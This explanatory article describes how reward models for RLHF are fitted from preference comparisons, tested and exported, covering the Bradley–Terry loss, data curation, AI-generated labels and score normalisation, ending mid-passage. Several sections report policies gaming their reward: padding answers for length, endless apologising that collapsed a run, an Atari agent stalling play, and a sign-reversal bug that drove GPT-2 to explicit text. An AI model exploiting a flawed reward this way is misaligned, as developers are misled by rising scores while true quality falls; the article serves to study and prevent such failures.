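# Building a reward model from preference data and testing it before policy training

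## What a reward model is for, and why it is tested before training

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a request and a reply and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the reply. Developers use that number to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes those parameters in small steps until the outputs improve by some measure. The reward model is trained first, on choices that people or other AI systems have made between pairs of replies. The language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

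A user gives the language model a prompt, and the text it returns is the response. The model writes the response one fragment at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes from all the text before it, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training shifts probability from bad responses to good ones.

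Policy training needs a way to judge which responses are good. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists three sources of reward now in use: a program that verifies the response, a language model that grades it against a written rubric, and a preference reward model, which suits open-ended tasks that no program can check. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates such a task with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat couplets and the other is looser, and no fact determines which is better.

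### Comparing instead of grading

Developers usually ask people which of two responses is better. The answer, stored with the prompt and both texts, is a preference comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered only with the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose the second response. The record doesn't include the reasons for that choice, so nobody fitting a model to this one record can tell whether the rater was swayed by the correct name, the extra detail or the note of caution. A response can also win without being correct because, as Lambert points out, both responses in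 a pair may be wrong, one of them less badly.

Asking people to write the ideal response would give richer data, but Liu and colleagues observe that judging between two candidates is often much easier than writing a perfect one from scratch. Grading each response on a scale requires a grader to hold the same standard from the first item to the last, while a comparison needs no standard beyond the pair in view. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) made this argument for judging dialogue systems.

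Later measurements modestly support this. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they graded items singly. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that annotators agreed more, and worked faster, when making comparisons.

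*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) finds that a simple rating, such as a thumbs-up, can be cheaper to collect and easier to give than a comparison, and that comparisons are most useful for ordering the top candidates once those have been identified. The format of the question also affects the answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had people rate responses one at a time and then side by side, and the two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities in the two settings. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore reflects the qualities people notice when they see two texts side by side.

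### Why a learned score stands in for people

A policy in training produces far more text than people could judge. Christiano and colleagues faced the same problem in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People chose between short clips of an agent's behaviour, and part of the agent's goal was "making as few queries as possible to the human". The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that this approach needs feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

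Suppose a modest training run for a language model makes 1,000 updates, each using 64 prompts with eight responses per prompt. That is 512,000 responses to score. A person spending one minute on each would need about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The computers would sit idle while waiting for the scores, because each update needs its scores before the next can begin.

Developers instead fit a reward model to a set of stored comparisons and use it to score responses. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next fragment of text, with one that gives a single number. They then adjust the parameters until the preferred response in each stored pair tends to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability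 that one response is preferred to the other. Only the difference matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, as Lambert notes. A score of 3.2 can therefore be judged only against the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the stored comparisons, without a separate reward network. Lambert rates it as simpler but slightly worse in results, and Liu and colleagues see a case for an explicit reward model when data are scarce or the statistical assumptions may fail. Developers can also examine an explicit model's scores before any policy trains on them.

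### One policy update

For a prompt such as "Explain why the sky is blue", the training program samples four responses from the policy, and the reward model scores them 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4. The average is 1.2, so the responses differ from it by +0.9, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.8. The program calculates how to change each parameter to make each response more probable. It then makes one small update towards the first two responses, with more weight on the first, and away from the other two. The updated policy responds to the next prompt. After thousands of these updates, all made without human involvement, the kinds of response that scored well have become common and those that scored badly rare.

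GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) measures each response against its own group and, in its standard form, also divides by the spread of the group's scores. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older algorithm that early RLHF systems used, trains an additional network to estimate the expected score and measures responses against that estimate. Both limit how far one batch of responses can change the policy.

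The same score can also improve responses without changing the policy's parameters. In best-of-n, a program samples n responses, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this ranking of outputs alongside policy training and the filtering of data for later training. In each case the reward model's score is the optimisation target, the quantity that the procedure is meant to increase.

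### Keeping the policy near its starting point

If training optimized only the score, the policy could learn to produce any text that scores well, including text that no sensible writer would produce. Training therefore usually limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, a frozen copy made before the updates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy has moved. To estimate it, a program samples responses from the current policy, divides each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios.

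Suppose the reference policy opens one response in ten with "Certainly!" and the trained policy opens one in two that way. Counting only this feature, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.51 nats,

a nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Training then aims to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy,

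where β is a number that the developers choose. A large β holds the policy close to where it began, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score. The penalty bites hardest when the policy gives substantial probability to text that the reference policy would almost never have produced.

Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026, but notes that many training runs for reasoning, where programs that check answers supply the reward, switch it off. There is more reason to keep it when the reward comes from a reward model. However, the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, so a fault in the score close to that point can still do damage.

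### What goes wrong when a score becomes a target

Developers fit a reward model to comparisons of responses that existing models wrote, then use it to score responses from a policy that changes as it is trained on those scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a moving-target problem, because the optimised policy produces a different distribution of responses from the one in the comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate to styles, lengths and formats that were rare in its data.

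Any learned model makes mistakes on unfamiliar input. Optimisation makes a reward model's mistakes more harmful because it favours responses with high scores, including those scored too high. The candidate response with the top score is probably good, but it is also more likely than most to be overrated. If the reward model scores a good response too low, the policy loses that response and produces similar ones less often. The error compounds when a bad response is scored too high, because the policy produces it more often and each further high score makes it more frequent still.

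The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which nobody can compute because it is what people would think of each response if they could judge all of them carefully.

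Even a small fault in a reward model can matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model's score equals a response's true quality plus 0.2 points for every 100 words, and the stored comparisons involve responses of 150 to 250 words whose quality typically differs by a full point. The length bonus then differs by at most 0.2 points between two responses, so the model prefers the worse one only when it is longer and they differ in quality by less than 0.2 points. The model would therefore look excellent on new comparisons of the same kind.

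Now a policy trains on the reward model. Padding is easier to produce than insight. Suppose each extra 100 words of padding lowers true quality by 0.1 points but still raises the score by a net 0.1. When responses have grown from 200 words to 1,200, the proxy reward has risen by one point and the true reward has fallen by one point. A developer watching the score would see steady progress. In practice, true quality often improves for a while before it falls. The later stretch, where quality falls as the proxy reward rises, is called overoptimisation.

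Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. An overoptimised policy still gets high scores from the reward model on new prompts. Because the fault is in the reward model, using it to score the policy on new prompts will not reveal the problem.

In practice, reward models can have cruder faults than a length bonus. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that came to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising, the scores stayed inflated and the training run collapsed.

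### The order of work

The sequence of work follows from the way these faults arise.

1. Collect preference comparisons, ideally on responses from the policy that will train or a close relative of it.
2. Fit the reward model to them.
3. Freeze its parameters and export it, packaged with everything another training system needs to reproduce its scores.
4. Test the exported reward model.
5. Start the policy updates.
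6. Watch the policy with measures other than the score it is training on.

The reward model is frozen before testing because test results apply only to the parameters tested and the way the model was run. If either changes afterwards, the results no longer describe the model in use. Each kind of test measures something different about the model.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | On comparisons kept out of the fitting, does the preferred response get the higher score? |
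| Calibration | When the scores imply a 70% chance that people prefer one response, do people prefer it about 70% of the time? |
| Overoptimisation | As selection or training pushes the score up, at what point does true quality stop rising? |
| Uncertainty | Do several separately fitted reward models disagree about a response, so that its score deserves less trust? |
| Shortcuts | Does the score change when only length, layout or some other irrelevant feature changes? |
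| Downstream value | Do reward models with better test results go on to produce better policies? |

Testing the reward model before the first update can save compute. Scoring a few thousand stored pairs takes little, whereas Lambert reports that single experiments on scaling up reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time on the specialised chips that train these models. Testing early also matters because, once training has begun, a rising score looks the same whether the policy is improving or, as with the invented length bonus, padding its answers.

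Passing these tests does not guarantee a well-behaved policy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) makes this point about high accuracy on familiar kinds of comparison, and adds that researchers increasingly want to judge reward models by the policies they produce. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests on the finished system, even if its reward is high.

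Developers also repeat this sequence. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) went through five rounds of RLHF, and according to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training. As the policy changes, the old comparisons become less representative of its responses, so developers may collect new ones and refit the reward model. The refitted model has new parameters and possibly new faults, so the earlier test results do not apply to it.

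## Turning comparisons into a fitted score, from 1952

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items from the results of paired comparisons. Their model gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths combined. If A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, A wins four times in five. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

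P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). It turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 into 0.73 and a gap of 3 into 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

### Finding the scores

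The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose judges prefer response A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B to C in 7 of 10. If g is A's score minus B's, the likelihood of the A–B results is proportional to σ(g)^8 × (1 − σ(g))^2. It peaks where σ(g) equals the observed share of 0.8, so the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The gap between B and C is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Nobody has compared A with C, but the gap between them is the sum of the other two, ln 4 + ln(7/3) ≈ 2.23. Since σ(2.23) ≈ 0.90, the model predicts that judges would prefer A to C about nine times in ten.

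Training programs minimise a loss, so they take the logarithm of the likelihood, reverse its sign and average over the comparisons:

loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w is the response the judge chose and y_l is the one the judge rejected. A model that scores every response alike has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.05, and if it scores it 3 points below, the loss is 3.05. Training on a comparison raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

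The loss cannot reach zero while judges disagree. On the ten A–B comparisons, the lowest possible average loss is 0.50 because two results contradict the other eight. If A had won all ten, no finite gap between the scores would minimize the loss, and training could keep lowering it by widening the gap.

Setting C's score to 0 puts B at 0.85 and A at 2.23, but adding 100 to all three scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The added constant can differ between prompts, because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. These comparisons therefore don't determine whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

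### What the formula assumes

The model puts all responses to a prompt on one scale. Suppose half the raters want short responses and half want long ones. A short response and a long one then split the votes evenly and get equal scores, although every rater prefers one to the other.

A single scale also makes the predicted preferences transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model must predict that A beats C even more often. Real votes can break this rule. If the judges in the example had also compared A with C and split five to five, no set of scores could match all three results. The best fit would predict 63% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 67% for A over C, against observed shares of 80%, 70% and 50%.

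Multiplying the probabilities of separate comparisons is correct only if the labels are independent. They often aren't, because one rater may judge many responses to the same prompt in a single sitting.

The sigmoid is an assumption about how judges err. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a broader model in which each response has a distribution of possible scores, and the preference probability is the chance that a score drawn for one response exceeds a score drawn for the other. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from particular assumptions about those distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the formula as a local approximation that holds for the kinds of response in the sample, not as a theory of human values.

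### From a table of scores to a network

Bradley and Terry's original method estimates a separate score for each item, which works if every item appears in many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses provide N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The method also can't score a response that the policy has yet to write.

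In 1973, Springall made an item's score a weighted sum of its measured features, so an analyst could score a new team before its first match. A reward model also uses a weighted sum, but a language model computes the features. At each position in the prompt and response, the network produces a list of numbers summarising the text up to that point, so the list at the last position covers the whole response. A new last layer, called the scalar head, multiplies each number in that final list by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. The network scores the two responses separately, and only the loss uses both scores.

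Sun and colleagues prove that a network fitted to such features can recover the differences in true reward, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth reward. Their bound is looser when one response is almost certain to win, so comparisons between responses of fairly similar quality are better for estimating the size of a difference in reward.

### The recipes of 2017 to 2022

Four projects involving OpenAI researchers developed the standard method. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* fitted neural networks to people's choices between clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to the language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used it for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). *Training language models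 to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

| Project | Judgement collected | Reward model | Where the developers set the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari, 2017 | Better of two clips, each one to two seconds long | Three networks, averaged | Mean 0, constant spread |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Best of four texts | 774 million parameters | Mean 0, variance 1 on the original model's texts |
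| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Better of two summaries, on a nine-point scale | 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters | Reference summaries average 0 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine responses | 6 billion parameters | Human-written demonstrations average 0 |

People sometimes press the wrong key or misread a clip, even when the better choice is obvious. The plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, one contrary label produces a loss of 10, and training shrinks a gap that was correct. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05. The loss on a single comparison then cannot exceed −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The three language-model projects did not include this allowance in their losses.

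Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, to get more information from each prompt they read. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options, so the probability of choosing a text is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all four exponentiated scores. Tuning GPT-2 for style took only 5,000 of these judgements, and people preferred the resulting text to the original model's 86% of the time. The researchers also tried using one network for both the policy and the reward model, but couldn't make it work. There were at most 60,000 labelled examples for the reward and two million training episodes for the policy, so the shared network either learned the reward task too little or overfitted it.

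In summarisation, the trained policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Changing the loss would not have fixed this problem, because a reward model that fits its labels perfectly also fits the raters' habits.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing the labelling much more closely. Raters went through paid training, compared their answers with the researchers' and asked questions in a shared chat room. Before seeing the original post, they wrote down their interpretation of each summary, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. The project's public dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Because the order of the data and the random starting weights of the head affected the result, the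 team trained three to ten versions of each reward model and kept the one that did best on validation data.

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. The team at first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine was in eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on the same text eight times, and all 36 comparisons came from one person's ranking.

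The team then put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch element. The program scores each of the nine responses once, computes the 36 differences and averages their losses before updating the parameters. This ended the overfitting and improved accuracy on validation data. It also took much less computation, since nine evaluations replace the 72 needed to score every pair. The averaging gives a prompt with nine responses the same weight as one with four, which has only six pairs. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons.

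Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference. More than one pass over the data quickly hurt validation results. The 2019 and 2020 projects had also stopped after one pass, a default that RewardBench 2 revisited in 2025. The InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

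### Preparing the comparisons

Raters often find two responses equally good. Christiano and colleagues stored a tie as half a vote for each response, which draws the two scores together, and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. The InstructGPT team dropped ties. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did not let raters declare ties in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, because they hoped raters would look harder for differences. Raters could choose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" for either response, or mark both as invalid. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that developers often collect such graded answers and then reduce them to a win or loss for training.

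When annotators have to choose, it matters more which of their judgments are trusted. Nvidia's vendor sent each task to three to five people. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar verdicts for each task, discarded the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart, and averaged the three verdicts for each remaining task. They also removed the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, a small dataset with unusually consistent labels.

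Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their training data generally made their reward models less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. The researchers did keep only confident labels in the validation set, so that noise would not obscure which reward model was best. Their raters were trained and closely supervised, so even a low-confidence label probably contained some information. This may not be true of pairs that a developer gathers from public datasets of unknown quality.

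Raters may also favour a response because of its position. In the Nvidia data they preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether raters favoured what they read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. A reward model with a scalar head scores each response alone, with no information about its position. A pure position effect therefore adds noise to the labels, unless one source of responses appears in the favoured position more often, which randomising the order prevents.

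Duplicates and careless splits can make a reward model look better than it is. Suppose a developer takes the 36 pairs from one InstructGPT ranking and sets aside four at random for testing. Nearly every response in the test pairs will also appear in training, and training pairs that rank A over B and B over C already imply the answer for a test pair of A and C. All pairs from a prompt should therefore go to the same side of the split. Lambert describes how developers turn one conversation into many training prompts that share most of their text, so these prompts should also be kept together.

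The InstructGPT team split the data by user because prompts from the same user tend to be similar. They removed prompts that shared a long opening passage, accepted at most 200 prompts per user, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts.

A reward model can learn the tastes of particular raters as well as the content of particular prompts. To measure the effect of raters, the InstructGPT team divided them into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the held-out group. The drop is small, given that raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which limits the accuracy any model can reach. However, all of these raters had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result does not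 show that the scores match the preferences of people outside that pool.

The responses in the comparisons should also resemble those that the policy will write. In one of the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On the Atari game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and played endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and no later comparisons corrected it. Ziegler and colleagues also found that continually refreshing the comparisons helped with summaries, where people preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time. Refreshing them made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

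Continuous collection was hard to run because it tied labelling, reward fitting and policy training into one system. A bug in any part stopped everything, and poor raters could influence the reward model before anyone noticed them. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting new comparisons in batches instead, only between rounds of policy training. Stiennon and colleagues did this. Their comparisons mixed human-written summaries with samples from several generations of models, including best-of-n selections, and they trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far.

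Lambert still considers matching essential in 2026, but adds that the evidence for it is thinly documented and comes partly from companies' reports of collecting data in repeated rounds.

### Human labels and AI labels

Collecting new human comparisons for every round is expensive. Lambert describes a $500,000 contract as small. It lasts around six weeks, and the early batches are likely to contain the most unusable data. A language model can judge pairs for far less money. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a model guided by written principles. Google's RLAIF (2023), short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, found that AI and human labels led to policies of similar quality on summarisation and dialogue.

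The labelling prompt can be very short. The one in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) contains a conversation and two possible responses, and asks the model to judge them by a single principle alone, answering only A or B. A developer can record the letter, or use the probability the model assigns to each letter as a fractional label, much as the 2017 project used half votes for ties.

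Developers can build some preference pairs without a judge. In mathematics, they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert also gives the example of asking a model for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g", then asking again without that condition. The constrained poem becomes the chosen response to the full instruction, and the other poem becomes the rejected response.

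Companies mostly keep secret how they divide the work between people and models. Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of a mixed approach. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training. The work had two stages.

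The first stage involved human annotators and covered about one million pairs over eight rounds. The annotators produced "gold" labels under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and have an AI system run any code, but left the final judgement to them. Language models produced a larger set of "silver" labels. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then searched the unlabelled pool for similar pairs, taking up to eight for each gold pair the reward model got wrong. For each pair it got right, they took fewer the more confident it was. Several language models then voted on the label for each new pair. Each model saw similar gold examples with their human labels, and the order of the responses was randomised.

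The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label, and otherwise had language models judge it again. They also trained a reward model on the gold labels alone and filtered the pairs further by whether it agreed with their labels. Selecting data by agreement with a reward model risks preserving that model's mistakes, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the first stage.

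The team tested several parts of this procedure separately, using the reward model's average score on public benchmarks, which are sets of comparisons with known answers. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the score. Having language models filter the data without human examples added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation added 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points over their unaided labels.

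A separate experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| Method | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 71.0 | |
| Annotators see the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| They also see notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| They follow the full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each method used a different subset of the data, and the subsets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgement is within that range. People improved the data mainly when they had guidance and could check facts, so the experiment is poor evidence that a human label is better than an AI label simply because a human gave it.

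Liu, Zeng and colleagues also used the 14 million pairs that had failed the filters. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and added them to the training data. The average score of the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels must have been reversed.

### Disputes over the loss

A developer who has ratings as well as comparisons can train the network to predict the ratings directly by regression, minimizing the squared difference between the predicted score and the rating. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues compared the two approaches using simulated raters who knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better for robots, where rewards varied widely in scale, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

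For language models, a fair test of ratings against comparisons needed both on the same responses, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* supplied. Raters scored each response in a pair from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and also said which they preferred. Their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in ratings. The comparisons still added detail, because raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

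Wang and colleagues also tested three ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The regular loss ignores it. The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts m from the gap inside the sigmoid, so the chosen response has to win by more when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, their own proposal, multiplies the regular loss by m, as if the dataset contained m copies of the pair. For a pair where the chosen response currently leads by 1 point, the losses are:

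| Verdict | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Better | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |

All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, the models trained with the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5, the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, and the one trained by regression on helpfulness scored 93.0. Sampling error is roughly half a point at that size, so the scaled loss and regression, the best version of each approach, performed about equally well. The researchers concluded that the choice of approach matters less than using all the information in the labels, including the strength of a preference.

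They then combined the two by training the regression model further with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which raised the result to 93.7. Extending the change in parameters beyond where training had stopped raised it to 94.1. The gain over regression alone is modest and rests on one benchmark, but it fits the evidence that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information.

Regression has a practical advantage because its scores keep the meaning of the rating scale. For example, a developer can remove every response scoring below 3. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, and the final combined model's scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

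Sun and colleagues question whether the Bradley–Terry model is necessary. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since changing the scores without changing the order leaves the best response the same. An ordinary classifier can do this by treating the two responses in a pair as separate examples, one labelled a win and the other a loss, and learning to predict the label from the text. Its output before conversion to a probability serves as the score.

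They tested the idea in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets. Existing reward models simulated human raters, with added errors that were more common when two responses were closer in quality. They used each fitted model to pick the best of 500 responses, then checked the pick against the simulated raters' own scores. Classifiers usually did better than Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

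Best-of-n selection suits this argument best because it uses only the order of the scores. Policy training also uses the sizes of the gaps between them. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a gap of 2 by about 55. Two reward models that rank responses identically can therefore produce quite different policies. The runs also fitted small models to precomputed features, whereas developers usually train the whole network.

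In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than the usual comparisons of responses to the same prompt, especially when a prompt's responses were too alike. This advantage may not carry over to human labels. A simulated rater already has a score for every response and can compare any two, but a person would find it much harder to decide whether one user's poem is better than another user's recipe.

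Liu, Zeng and colleagues found little benefit from changing the loss. Among published reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, an open language model from Google, the original Bradley–Terry version had a better average across benchmarks than every variant with a modified loss. They limit the finding to that family of models. They trained their own reward models with only the regular Bradley–Terry loss. The version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

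## Freezing and exporting the fitted model, from 2019

In 2019 a change to OpenAI's training code reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone, and the bug trained it to do the opposite. Reversing the whole training target would normally produce gibberish, because it would also reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals cancelled for that term and the penalty still kept the policy writing natural English. Raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished.

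"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested that training needed something like Toyota's Andon cord, so that any rater could stop a run that was going wrong. Before the run, passing one cheerful continuation and one explicit one through the code that computes the policy's reward would have exposed the reversed sign in seconds, because the explicit one would have scored higher. This check has to use the policy-training code, because a reward model can score perfectly in the program that fitted it and still have its sign reversed later. A second check should confirm that the penalty works in the right direction. If two responses have equal scores, the one whose probability has risen more relative to the reference policy should get the lower total.

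### Choosing a checkpoint

A fitting run periodically saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and the developer has to pick one to freeze. Many developers use RewardTrainer, from Hugging Face's open-source library TRL. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, RewardTrainer by default saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, makes three passes over the data and runs no evaluation on held-out comparisons. Unless the developer changes these settings, the exported model is the last checkpoint. In *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course, Lambert still gives one pass as the norm.

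NVIDIA's training library, NeMo RL, lets developers name several validation sets. According to *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, developers should specify which metric on which set determines the checkpoint to keep.

The choice of evaluation set can change which reward model scores highest. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project with reward models of three sizes. Across all validation comparisons, the largest model was right 68.9% of the time and the smallest 62.8%, but on one batch of labels the smallest led by 77.1% to 74.5%.

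Choosing the candidate with the highest validation accuracy also tends to overstate how accurate that model is. If ten models were all truly right 70% of the time and each was tested on its own 1,000 validation comparisons, the best would score about 72% by chance. Developers should therefore report accuracy on comparisons that were not used to choose the model.

### Shifting and scaling the scores

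The loss constrains only the differences between scores, so their overall level is arbitrary and can change from one training run to the next. Huang and colleagues fitted each of their models four times with different random seeds. For the middle-sized model, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across runs, larger than the spread of about 1.4 among scores within a run. The size of the gaps between scores also differs between models. In a forum thread called *Interpretation of scores*, a user reported that one public reward model's gaps were four to five times as large as those of other models.

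OpenAI's 2019 code corrected both the level and the spread, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains how. The code multiplies every score by a gain, g, and adds a bias, b. To find them, it scores a sample of responses from the original language model and computes

g = target standard deviation / observed standard deviation

b = target mean − g × observed mean

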